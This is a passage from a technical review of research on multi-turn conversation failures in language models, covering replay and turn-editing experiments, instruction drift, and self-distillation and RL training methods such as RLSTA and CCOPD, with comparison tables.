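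Across 2,973 conversations, removing the replies raised the average score from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gain is roughly a seventh of the gap between full prompts and sharded conversations, which averages about .19 for these five models.

Results varied widely around this average. Without the models' earlier replies, scores rose by .223 on Actions, where the model has to call software tools, but fell by .133 on Code. Four of the five models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by .149. In the four task families where an answer is either right or wrong, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

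An earlier reply can help if it contains a half-finished program that needs only a small change, or an intermediate result that the model would otherwise have to work out again. Some of the harm from removing replies may also come from the method. If the model asked whether any snowballs melt and the user answered "yes, 2 every 15 minutes", that answer is harder to understand without the question. The replay can't correct for this because it keeps the user's messages unchanged. It therefore measures the replies' effect within a fixed conversation, whereas a real user would have written something else after a different reply.

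Replacing long replies with one word also makes the history much shorter, which could help a model regardless of what the replies said. To test this, Li and colleagues selected 300 conversations in advance and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original. In the 264 usable cases, the gain was .068 with long replacements and .069 with short ones. Both are higher than .027 because this is a smaller, different sample. Length alone therefore can't explain the effect, although a page of one repeated word is unusual and may affect a model in other ways.

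### Editing one reply at a time

Removing every reply doesn't show which one caused the errors. In a method they call Turn Surgery, Li and colleagues replaced one reply, kept everything before it, and had the model regenerate its later replies to the same user messages. They applied this to 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full prompt.

In 151 of these conversations (63.7 per cent), at least one such edit improved the final score. Two thirds of the 151 had several positions where an edit helped, so the outcome often did not depend on one particular reply. For tasks with right-or-wrong answers, a single edit turned failure into success in 48.4 per cent of conversations. Averaged over conversations, 57.6 per cent of individual edits made no difference, 31.5 per cent helped and 10.8 per cent did harm. The position of the edited reply hardly mattered,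 which counts against simple remedies such as deleting the oldest replies or the latest one.

The figure of 63.7 per cent probably overstates how often a particular reply is to blame. Regenerating the rest of a conversation can change its outcome by luck, and each conversation had about six replies to edit, which gave it about six chances to improve. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice more, 43 had the same kind of effect every time. The sample also favours improvement, because every conversation on tasks with right-or-wrong answers had already failed, so no edit could lower the score.

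Li and colleagues then looked inside one of the models, Qwen3-14B, for a sign that identified harmful replies. They compared its internal states, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer, before and after each edit. Edits that improved the score changed these states more than edits with no effect, once the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. The amount of attention on a reply did not predict whether replacing it would help. A shift in attention across the earlier replies accompanied helpful edits on Actions, but not on Code or Data-to-Text. The researchers also restored the original internal state at a later point to see whether the benefit would disappear. They found only weak evidence that it did, and only on Data-to-Text.

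This makes it doubtful that a single internal fault causes all the failures. It also limits what one can infer from Lin and colleagues' attention ratio, which comes only from maths problems. But the search covered one model and three kinds of task, and it could easily have missed the real mechanism by measuring too coarsely or too finely.

### How .027 and 70 to 90 per cent can both be right

A gain of .027 from removing all earlier replies doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that those replies cause most errors, because the two findings cover different sets of conversations. Chen and colleagues count only failures, on problems that the model can usually solve. Li and colleagues average over all conversations, including the many that went well and those on problems that the model can't solve in any format.

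On right-or-wrong tasks, removing the replies repaired many failures but raised the success rate only slightly. About 31 per cent of the 1,924 conversations failed. Removal repaired half of these, adding 15.7 percentage points to the success rate, but it also spoiled about 15 per cent of the successes, subtracting 10.1 points. The net gain was 5.6 points, and it would have been less than 15 points even if removal had repaired 80 per cent of the failures. The average across all tasks is lower still because the effect was close to zero in the other two task families.

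So the fairest comparison with 70 to 90 per cent is the 50.9 per cent of failures that Li and colleagues rescued. Several things could explain the remaining difference. Some of the 595 failures were on problems that the model would also have failed with the full prompt, and Chen and colleagues excluded most such cases. Removal also deletes useful content, so it may not repair a conversation even when a bad reply caused the failure. But GPT-4o may also have attributed to earlier replies some mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

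The effect of earlier replies also varies by model and task. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, neutral replies raised Qwen3-8B's maths score by nearly 15 points, while the average effect on maths across the five models in the replay study was small. Earlier replies clearly cause many failures, but the claim that they cause most errors is safe only for certain models and tasks. Training a model to ignore everything it wrote earlier would also discard the replies that help.

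### Conversations with real users

All these experiments use tasks that researchers cut into pieces. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, instead examined logs of real conversations with chatbots. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the users' later messages given different parts of the conversation history, and GPT-5 judged the answers.

When a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply, the answers were shorter and often at least as good as with the full history. Keeping only the last exchange often worked equally well. Replacing all the replies with a placeholder while keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. However, these earlier replies were logged from other chatbots. When the models continued from their own replies, omitting them often did no measurable harm.

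A model classified 36.4 per cent of real users' messages after the first as answerable without any conversation history. Bad earlier replies may therefore do less harm in real conversations than in sharded tasks, where every message adds to the same problem.

Language models still carry over errors or habits from their earlier replies, which Huang and colleagues call *context pollution*. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked to use t-SNE instead. The model kept a UMAP setting, which caused a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged pollution in 14.3 per cent of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and in 39.3 per cent of the 150 conversations. Most often, the model continued with an earlier task or assumption although the user had asked for something new.

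In the most common kinds of polluted case, the researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the new answers showed pollution. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was almost inevitable, since a model can't carry over an error that its history no longer contains. The comparison also doesn't show that the new answers were better overall.

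When Huang and colleagues left the model's earlier replies out of sharded maths problems, accuracy recovered only partially, as it did for Lin and colleagues. Huang's group also trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether the model should see its earlier replies. This kept more than 99 per cent of the full-history performance with 87 per cent of the tokens. The reduction is useful, but the classifier mainly finds replies the model can do without, which is easier than finding the ones that mislead it.

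### A gap between what users mean and what models infer

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model is not at fault for answering early, because users expect a provisional answer and training for helpfulness rewards one. A misunderstanding can arise when the user then adds a fragment such as "20 an hour" without objecting to that answer. The model may take the fragment as approval of its assumptions so far, when the user meant it as a correction.

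They split performance into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = sum over possible intents of P(reply | intent) · P(intent | conversation)

A model's success depends on how well it can carry out a task once it knows what the user wants, and how well it can work out what that is. Suppose a model solves 95 per cent of the problems it understands, but understands only 60 per cent of conversations. If it fails whenever it misunderstands, it will solve 57 per cent overall. On this view, a bigger or better-trained model would gain little, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information to identify the user's intent, and the model falls back on what an average user would want.

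This explanation is plausible for real requests, but it fits the sharded test less well, because the user has stated every fact by the last turn. When Laban and colleagues put the same shards into one message, models kept about 95 per cent of their full-prompt performance, so the wording was clear enough. Some newer models also lose less performance, which counts against the claim that better models can't close the gap.

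Liu and colleagues offer a remedy that requires no training. A second language model, the *mediator*, reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model wrote by comparing a few failed conversations with the full prompts for the same tasks. The table shows average scores over Code, Database, Actions and Math.

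| Model | Full prompt | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with full prompts, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovers more than half of the loss in every case. Mem0, a system that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them when needed, raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model retains the facts but fails to infer how the user wants to apply them.

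But the experiment can't distinguish their explanation from the others. The assistant sees only the rewritten request, so the mediator both clarifies the user's intent and removes all of the assistant's earlier replies. One of the generated rules for the mediator is to take information from the user alone and ignore what the AI wrote. The gains were largest on Actions, at 40 to 46 points, which is also where removing the replies helped most in the replay study.

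Separating the two effects requires comparing the mediator with a version that removes the replies but leaves the user's messages unchanged. Lin and colleagues ran nearly this comparison on maths problems with Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was 79.6 per cent when a second copy of the model rewrote the conversation as one request, and 80.6 per cent when neutral text replaced the earlier replies and nothing was rewritten. For this model and task, clarifying the request added nothing beyond the effect of removing the replies. The mediator may add more on other tasks, or with users who really are unclear.

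### Fading attention to the opening instruction

An older explanation concerns the start of the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a chatbot talked to each other, each with its own system prompt. One might be told to always answer in French, for example, and the other to always answer with joy. Each round, the researchers asked one of them a test question and used a short program to check whether it still followed its instruction. Llama 2 70B followed its instructions noticeably less within eight rounds, and even began to adopt those of the other chatbot.

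The researchers then measured how much attention a smaller version of Llama 2 gave to the system prompt. The prompt's share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have declined smoothly, with a 100-token prompt receiving 10 per cent after 1,000 tokens and 5 per cent after 2,000. The researchers' mathematical explanation, for a simplified model, is that the model's own text stays close to what came before, while the other speaker's messages introduce new material that competes with the prompt.

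Kenneth Li and colleagues state that this shows only that attention and obedience fall together. They also changed the attention directly, using a method called split-softmax that raises the system prompt's share of attention from p to pᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.25 becomes 0.5. The model then followed its instructions better, but scored lower on a test of general knowledge. Extra attention can therefore strengthen an instruction, but this doesn't prove that the instruction weakened because it lost attention.

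Fading attention may well explain why a chatbot stops following an instruction to speak French. It explains errors in sharded tasks less well, because the decisive fact can be the most recent one. In the snowball problem, the model goes wrong right after it is told that the snowballs melt. Replacing earlier replies with neutral text of the same length improves performance, even though the opening message remains just as far away.

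Drift from an instruction doesn't have to keep growing. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama 3.1 models and a small Qwen model, partly on a rewriting task with increasingly contradictory instructions and partly as simulated users in τ-bench. At each turn, they measured the KL divergence between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which had the user's original goal and the same history. The divergence fluctuated from turn to turn but levelled off.

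To estimate this level, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change in divergence:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b · Dₜ

When b is negative, divergence tends to move toward −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, that level was 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered it to 17.6, and reminders also improved the ratings from a model judge.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. But random variation around a fixed level also produces a negative slope, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. A stable level can also be a poor one, since a small model differs from GPT-4.1 from the first turn for many reasons besides forgetting and can stay equally far from the user's goal throughout. The more limited finding that divergence stops growing after a few turns is consistent with the regrouping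 experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which most of the loss in reliability came at the second message.

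## Training on the model's own answer to the full prompt

A model that goes wrong over several turns can usually solve the same task from one complete message. During training, the developer already knows everything the user will say, so they can run the model on each task twice, once with the full prompt and once with the conversation, and use the full-prompt run as the teacher for the conversation run. This is a form of *self-distillation*. It needs no stronger model, which would be hard to find because the strongest models also lose performance over several turns.

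The simplest version would be to collect the model's correct answers to full prompts and use SFT to train it to give those answers at the end of the conversations. But the model would then train on text it wouldn't have written after those histories. Two methods from 2026, RLSTA and CCOPD, avoid this by having the model write its final reply from the messy history and then measuring how well that reply fits the full prompt.

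### RLSTA: a reward for fitting the full prompt

Chen and colleagues designed RLSTA (reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors) to break what they call contextual inertia. It works as follows:

1. Cut 800 school maths problems into shards and generate conversations. In some, the user adds one fact at a time. In others, the user first states the whole problem with wrong values and then corrects them.
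2. Have the model answer each problem several times from the conversation history and several times from the full prompt. Keep a history only if the full prompt leads to correct answers more often.
3. Sample eight final replies to each remaining history.
4. Score each reply, and update the model with GRPO.

The score has two parts:

R = R_v + α · R_s

R_v is the verifier's verdict, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. R_s is the *anchor reward*. For a reply with tokens y₁ to y_T and a full prompt c, it is

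R_s = [ π_ref(y₁ | c) · π_ref(y₂ | c, y₁) · … · π_ref(y_T | c, y₁, …, y_T₋₁) ]^(1/T)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reference model assigns to the reply's tokens, given the full prompt. Without the exponent 1/T, long replies would score lower just because they have more tokens.

Suppose the model answers "3 hours" to the snowball problem, and the user then mentions the melting. The table shows two possible final replies, with made-up probabilities given the full prompt.

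| Reply | 60 | ÷ | 20 or 12 | = | 3 or 5 | hours | R_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

The low probability comes at 20, where the reply leaves out the melting. The wrong answer, 3, is quite probable under the reference model because it follows "60 ÷ 20 =". RLSTA sets α to one divided by the number of replies, here 1/8, so the total scores are 0 + 0.50/8 = 0.06 and 1 + 0.80/8 = 1.10.

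With this α, a correct reply always gets a positive advantage if at least one of the eight replies is wrong. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the verifier gives them the same score, but differences in R_s still give GRPO a training signal. Because R_s is averaged over tokens, the same slip at one token in a 200-token reply would change it by only about 1.4 per cent, and ordinary differences in wording could easily hide that.

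The model in training writes only the final reply. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the original histories for all the models, which could cause covariate shift. The effect was small in the one test of it. Qwen2.5-3B averaged .572 after training on its own histories and .553 after training on those from a Llama model, while the Llama model scored .500 after training on its own and .498 after training on Qwen's.

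### What RLSTA changes

Chen and colleagues measured inertia again after training, sorting the histories by whether the untrained model had gone on to answer correctly. Where it had, the trained model's final reply still closely resembled the reply before it, but the resemblance was clearly weaker for the other histories. Some of this difference follows from the trained model's better scores, since a model can hardly correct a wrong answer by repeating it. But the model had evidently not learned to start afresh every time. It correctly answered $3,000 when given the conversation about John's physical therapy, which still included the supposed insurance payment.

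RLSTA also performed about equally well with the anchor reward alone. This version still uses a verifier in step 2 to select the histories. With no verifier at all, results were lower but still comparable to ordinary GRPO with a verifier on the same data. That could make the method useful where no program can check the answer, although all the training problems were maths problems that a program could check. The check used in training was also loose. It accepted a reply if the correct answer was among its last four numbers, so a reply that mentioned both 3 and 5 hours could pass.

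A model that learns to rely less on earlier text might become worse at using long conversations. Chen and colleagues tested this on the Summary task, where the documents are tens of thousands of tokens long. The table shows how much of the relevant content the summaries covered, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Several turns, before | Several turns, after | One message, before | One message, after |
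|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | .359 | .433 | .524 | .520 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .446 | .441 | .594 | .590 |
| Qwen3-4B | .555 | .632 | .750 | .758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .384 | .434 | .549 | .555 |

Three of the four models improved in multi-turn conversations, and none lost more than half a point out of 100 in either format. Qwen2.5-7B improved a great deal on maths but not on this task, which suggests that the benefit doesn't carry over to every task.

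RLSTA also helped with a mixture of additions and corrections that was not in its training data. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 57.4 to 85.8 per cent when the user gave a series of flawed facts and then corrected them one by one. The researchers also trained a version of Qwen3-4B with its written reasoning switched off. The training still helped when the reasoning was switched on for testing, raising accuracy on sharded maths problems from 78.8 to 92.0 per cent.

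### CCOPD: comparing every token

CCOPD (canonical-context on-policy distillation), by Lin and colleagues, does without a verifier or any other reward. The student is the model in training, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model. The student reads a finished sharded conversation, including its own earlier replies, and writes a final reply. The teacher reads the full prompt followed by the student's reply. It writes nothing itself, but at each position in that reply it gives its probabilities for the next token. The loss is

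L = average over the tokens of the final reply of KL( π_θ(· | h, y₍<t₎) ‖ π₀(· | c, y₍<t₎) )

where π_θ is the student, π₀ the teacher, h the conversation, c the full prompt and y₍<t₎ the part of the reply before token t.

RLSTA reduces the comparison to one number for the whole reply, while CCOPD compares the complete lists of probabilities at every position. If the student writes "60 ÷ 20", CCOPD's loss is large at the third token, 20, and minimizing it directly raises the probability of 12 at that position.

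Lin and colleagues also show that if the KL divergence between the two distributions over complete answers is at most ε, the probability of giving the right answer can differ by at most √(ε/2) between the conversation and the full prompt. For ε = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. The actual loss only approximates this divergence, because it averages over tokens, while the bound uses the sum.

The main experiment used 6,000 sharded maths conversations to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, training a number of parameters equal to about half a per cent of the model's total. Accuracy on sharded maths problems rose from 65.9 to 82.5 per cent, while accuracy on full prompts stayed at 90.2 per cent.

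### Why the loss leaves out earlier replies

After the first message of the snowball problem, the student has seen only that Jay wants 60 snowballs. The teacher's full prompt also includes the rate and the melting, so the teacher would give a low probability to a sensible question about the rate and a high probability to a calculation with numbers the user hasn't mentioned. Training the student to match the teacher on early replies would teach it to invent facts. CCOPD therefore applies the loss only after the last user message, when both models have the same information.

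*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents that act over many steps. When the teacher was given a complete successful attempt, training could make the agent worse, because the teacher favoured copying that attempt over making the right decision at the current turn. To address this, the paper's method, HINT, condenses what happened later into feedback on a single turn.

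### Why the direction of the KL divergence matters

KL divergence gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. CCOPD uses *reverse* KL, which weights each difference by the student's probabilities, while *forward* KL weights it by the teacher's. The following example, again with made-up numbers, compares two possible students with the teacher when the reply so far is "60 ÷".

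| Next token | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| An opening bracket, as in (20 − 8) | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Forward KL | – | 1.13 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL | – | 0.44 | 0.78 |

Student A rarely produces one of the two correct continuations, but it almost never makes the mistake. Student B produces both but makes the mistake 30 per cent of the time. Forward KL is lower for student B, and reverse KL is lower for student A. Student A is the better choice when the aim is to stop the model from following its old assumptions.

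Switching from reverse to forward KL, with everything else unchanged, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on sharded maths problems modestly, from 82.5 to 79.0 per cent. Most of the gain over the untrained model therefore comes from the comparison with the full prompt, whichever direction of KL is used. The choice of teacher had a larger effect. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the student scored only 69.9 per cent, although the larger model is better at these problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that a teacher works best if its way of writing matches the student's.

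### Does the trained model rely less on its own mistakes?

In one of CCOPD's diagnostics, Lin and colleagues repeated their tests with planted wrong answers, this time on the trained model. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Input | Untrained | After CCOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Complete problem | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| … with a wrong solution as the model's own reply | 33.0 | 89.3 |
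| … with a wrong hint from the user | 63.1 | 88.3 |

Training almost eliminated the damage in both cases, even though CCOPD's training conversations did not include planted hints. The model seems to have learned to work out the answer from the facts of the problem, not just to distrust its own replies. This helps when the hint is false, but the test doesn't show how the model would treat a genuine correction from the user, which CCOPD's training did not cover either.

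The attention ratio also rose as intended, from 1.45 to 2.49. Each token of the user's facts now received about 12 times as much attention as a token of the model's guesses, though this shift alone doesn't explain the better answers.

In a test of whether the trained model could still use its earlier replies, the user asked it to choose a random whole number during the conversation and remember it. The number appeared only in the model's reply. At the end, the user asked for the sum of that number and the answer to the maths problem. The model got 82.5 per cent right, the same as without the extra number, so it does not ignore everything it wrote. But remembering a number on request is easier than deciding which parts of a half-finished program to keep, and there is no score for the untrained model for comparison.

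On maths problems, CCOPD training scored less than 2 points higher than editing the transcript, which brought the untrained model to 80.6 per cent by replacing its earlier replies with neutral text. But editing is riskier on other tasks. Removing the replies lowered scores on Code in the replay study by Jinnan Li and colleagues. CCOPD raised Qwen3-8B's sharded Code score from 33.2 to 49.4 per cent.

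Instructions that helped the untrained model made the trained one less accurate. Lin and colleagues found that telling it to restate the goal before each reply lowered accuracy from 82.5 to 79.6 per cent, and telling it to check for missing facts lowered accuracy to 77.7 per cent. They suspect that a wrong summary, or a wrong judgement about what is missing, adds another mistake that persists in later replies. By contrast, an instruction to abstain slightly improved RLSTA's results.

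### What training the last reply leaves out

Neither method can teach the model much beyond what it can already do with the full prompt. On problems from AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition, CCOPD raised sharded accuracy from 3.3 to 10.0 per cent, but accuracy with the full prompt stayed at 20.0 per cent. CCOPD's student also learns the teacher's mistakes. RLSTA's verifier offers some protection against this.

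Both methods also assume that the user eventually provides every necessary fact. If the user never mentions that the snowballs melt, there is no correct full prompt to compare with, and neither method trains the model to ask. Both methods train only the last reply, so the user may still have to read several baseless guesses first.

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) addresses the early replies by first adding a stage of SFT on conversations in which the model waits or asks for a specific missing fact until the information is complete. The final answers in these conversations are correct answers that the model itself gave when it received the same shards in a single message. After this stage the model tends to wait too long, so a second stage applies self-distillation to the final answer. The student writes the earlier replies and the teacher writes the final answer, and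 the loss compares the two models' probabilities for the tokens of that answer.

For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on sharded maths problems rose from 44.7 to 55.6 per cent with SFT and to 71.7 after both stages. The untrained model scored 71.5 with all the shards in one message, so the two stages closed the gap. When the earlier replies in the second stage came from a fixed collection instead of the student, accuracy reached only 60.0. This is strong evidence for training on the model's own histories. RLSTA's small differences between sources seem to conflict with it, but RLSTA's histories contained real attempts by another model, whereas the fixed collection here contained only prepared refusals to answer.

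Across five models, the method reached 92 to 100 per cent of the original single-message accuracy, and four of the five used 17 to 33 per cent fewer tokens per conversation. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, also improved in multi-turn conversations, but its accuracy with all the shards in one message fell from 60.2 to 52.6 per cent. The scoring gave credit for a correct attempt at any turn, which makes the results hard to compare with those for CCOPD.

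### A teacher for the middle of the conversation

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains the earlier replies without revealing later facts. At each of these turns, the teacher receives only the user's messages so far, without the model's previous replies. For the final reply, it also receives the full prompt. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. In a fifth of the training steps, the student is trained on full prompts so that it doesn't lose its ability to answer them.

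MAIGO gives less weight to early replies that fit the teacher's view badly. Let δ be the average difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities for the tokens of a reply, ignoring the sign, and let m be the median of δ over the conversation's early replies up to that point. The weight is

w = m / (m + δ)

A typical reply gets a weight of 0.5, and one with three times the median difference gets 0.25. Zheng and colleagues argue for giving less weight to the replies that have drifted furthest, even though they most need correction, because the teacher's judgement of them is less reliable.

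They tested the parts of the method on Qwen2.5-7B, averaging sharded accuracy over Math, Actions, Database and Code.

| Training | Sharded accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8 |
| MAIGO without training on earlier replies | 61.6 |
| MAIGO with equal weights for earlier replies | 62.8 |
| MAIGO | 66.1 |

About two thirds of the gain comes from the parts of MAIGO that don't involve the earlier replies. Training those replies adds 4.5 points, but only about one point if they are all weighted equally. MAIGO's teacher is the same kind of model and may also guess at a missing fact. The method should keep old guesses from spreading to new replies, but it does little to train the model not to guess.

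Accuracy rose most on Actions, from 17.8 to 46.8 per cent. But the untrained model reached 54.5 per cent on that task when Zheng and colleagues deleted all the earlier replies from its conversations. So even after training, the model had not fully learned to disregard earlier replies that lowered its accuracy.

Jiang and Huang (2026), in *SMOPD*, vary MAIGO slightly by leaving out the 20 per cent of tokens in each early reply that the student is most certain about, on the theory that these carry little useful information. Sharded accuracy on 200 maths problems rose by 1.0 to 2.5 points, depending on model size. Most of these figures come from a single training run each, and two identical runs of a related version differed by 2.5 points, so improvements this small are hard to establish. The better evidence is an average gain of 1.7 points over repeated runs with the 4-billion-parameter model.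 Jiang and Huang also tried giving more weight to the early replies in conversations that ended with a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by 4 points when they kept all the tokens.

### When the user considers a change

A full prompt is easy to construct if the user only adds facts, but harder if the user changes the task. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user proposes a change to one requirement and then accepts or rejects it. In the snowball problem, the user might suggest a target of 80 and then decide to stay with 60.

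Across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, average accuracy was 55.4 per cent in ordinary sharded conversations. It fell to 49.9 per cent when the user accepted a change and to 47.4 per cent when the user rejected one, although a rejected change leaves the task unchanged. In an analysis of ten models, about 60 per cent of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected value.

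The training method in this study, Intent-OPSD, gives the teacher a full prompt that matches the user's final decision. If the user accepts the proposed target of 80, the teacher's prompt uses 80; otherwise it uses 60 and omits the proposal. The student receives the whole conversation, and the loss again covers only its final reply. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over four small or medium-sized models and four kinds of task.

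| What the user does | Untrained | SFT | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds facts | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Also asks two clarifying questions | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Also proposes a change and accepts it | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Also proposes a change and rejects it | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |

Intent-OPSD had its largest advantage over SFT when the user accepted the change. After a rejected proposal it did no better than SFT, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems in that condition fell from 37.9 to 23.3 per cent. The rejected value appears in the user's message, so a model can't avoid it by relying on the user's words over its own. The confusion can also arise in a single turn. When Junle Chen and colleagues added a rejected proposal to a full prompt, the eight models' average accuracy fell from 91.7 to 84.2 per cent.

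## The three approaches compared on the same tasks

The choice between SFT, DPO and RL depends partly on what a developer has available for training. The table shows what the usual form of each approach relies on.

| | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Good replies to imitate | Pairs of better and worse replies, or of whole conversations | Tasks or opening messages, without example replies |
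| Who writes the histories | Usually people and another model, before training | Another model, or the model itself before training | The current model, with a script or simulated user |
| Source of feedback | Whoever selects the examples | People, a judge model or a verifier that ranks each pair | A verifier, reward model or judge that scores each rollout |
| Main cost | Writing or filtering good replies | Generating and ranking the pairs | Generating new conversations throughout training |
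| What it can't teach by itself | How to recover from mistakes that the recorded histories don't contain | Anything that doesn't distinguish the better half of a pair from the worse | Behaviour that the model never tries, or that the score doesn't reward |

Many methods combine elements of these approaches. REFUEL trains on pairs but uses conversation histories generated by the current model. RLSTA is GRPO with an extra reward for replies that fit the full prompt, and CCOPD replaces the score with the model's own probabilities given that prompt. Only a few studies have trained the same model with several approaches, and their results differ on how much each one helps.

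### Four small models trained on sharded maths

Chen and colleagues compared RLSTA with SFT, DPO and plain GRPO on four models. After filtering, 500 training histories remained for each Qwen model and 600 for Llama. The table gives the average score, from 0 to 1, on three tests: maths problems where the user adds facts, coding tasks where the user adds facts, and maths problems where the user corrects wrong facts.

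| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | .439 | .427 | .439 | .520 | .572 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .540 | .581 | .489 | .659 | .676 |
| Qwen3-4B | .652 | .693 | .667 | .731 | .784 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .398 | .421 | .375 | .473 | .498 |

GRPO beat SFT and DPO on every model, and RLSTA beat GRPO. But plain GRPO achieved between 60 per cent (Qwen3-4B) and 88 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B) of RLSTA's gain over the untrained model, so most of the improvement came from RL on difficult histories with a verifier, which doesn't require a theory of why the model goes wrong.

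The averages hide large differences between the tests. The next table averages each test over the four models.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | DPO | GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, user adds facts | .59 | .67 | .63 | .72 | .78 |
| Code, user adds facts | .26 | .28 | .28 | .30 | .34 |
| Maths, user corrects facts | .67 | .64 | .56 | .77 | .78 |

SFT and DPO helped when the user added facts but hurt when the user corrected them. GRPO helped in both cases. It achieved 92 per cent of RLSTA's gain on corrections, and on Qwen2.5-7B it scored slightly higher than RLSTA (.836 against .822). This is surprising because Chen and colleagues presented corrections as the case that needs a method aimed at contextual inertia. RLSTA's extra reward was more useful on code, which was not in the training data. GRPO achieved less than half of RLSTA's gain there, and it made Qwen2.5-3B slightly worse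 than before training.

The GRPO in this comparison is simpler than the version in RLAAR. The model wrote only the last reply to an existing conversation history, so training didn't have to divide credit among several turns. This takes less compute than RL over whole conversations, but the results don't show how that method would have compared.

### Why DPO may have been at a disadvantage

For SFT, Chen and colleagues placed a correct answer to the full prompt at the end of the sharded history. For DPO, they used that answer as the preferred reply and the model's original wrong answer as the rejected one.

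The two replies in such a pair differ in more than correctness. In the conversation about John's physical therapy, the untrained model's wrong reply began by adjusting its earlier calculation. An answer to a full prompt has no earlier calculation to adjust, so it starts from the beginning. A model trained with DPO could learn to tell the replies apart by their opening words, without learning anything about the arithmetic.

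The model was also unlikely to write the preferred reply after that history, whereas it wrote the rejected reply itself. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two replies' log-probabilities during training. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the rejected reply by 20 and that of the preferred reply by 5. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, although both replies have become less probable. Other replies must then have become more probable, and the loss does not ensure that those replies are right.

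This could explain why DPO did worst on corrections. If the user changes only a rate, a good reply may well repeat the earlier method with a new number, and training against such replies would do harm. Too few examples is an unlikely cause, because Llama's score on corrections fell from .585 to .368 with DPO even though its training data contained twice as many histories with corrections as the Qwen models' data. DPO made only one pass through the data, while SFT made up to five, but too little training is also an unlikely cause because it would leave a model's score close to where it started, not well below it.

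These explanations are conjecture, because Chen and colleagues tried only one way of making pairs. Xiong and colleagues paired right and wrong solutions that both came from the model, and their multi-turn DPO clearly improved on SFT. In the REFUEL experiments, DPO gained nearly 6 points when the model's own replies replaced recorded ones. The low scores here are therefore stronger evidence against this way of making pairs than against DPO.

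### On Qwen3-8B, the order partly reverses

Lin and colleagues compared CCOPD with SFT, GRPO and OPSD on Qwen3-8B, but did not include DPO. OPSD is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees the reference solution to each problem. All the training used maths, and the other five task families tested whether the benefit carried over to other tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 in sharded conversations.

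| Training | Math | Code | Actions | Database | Data-to-Text | Summary | Average without Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 33.2 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 23.8 | 13.6 | 36.9 |
| SFT | 65.9 | 39.3 | 84.7 | 68.3 | 23.7 | 12.7 | 46.1 |
| GRPO | 74.8 | 32.5 | 54.2 | 49.6 | 24.1 | 12.7 | 34.9 |
| OPSD | 56.2 | 35.4 | 67.5 | 60.8 | 24.2 | 9.4 | 39.9 |
| CCOPD | 82.5 | 49.4 | 83.7 | 70.0 | 29.4 | 14.4 | 49.8 |

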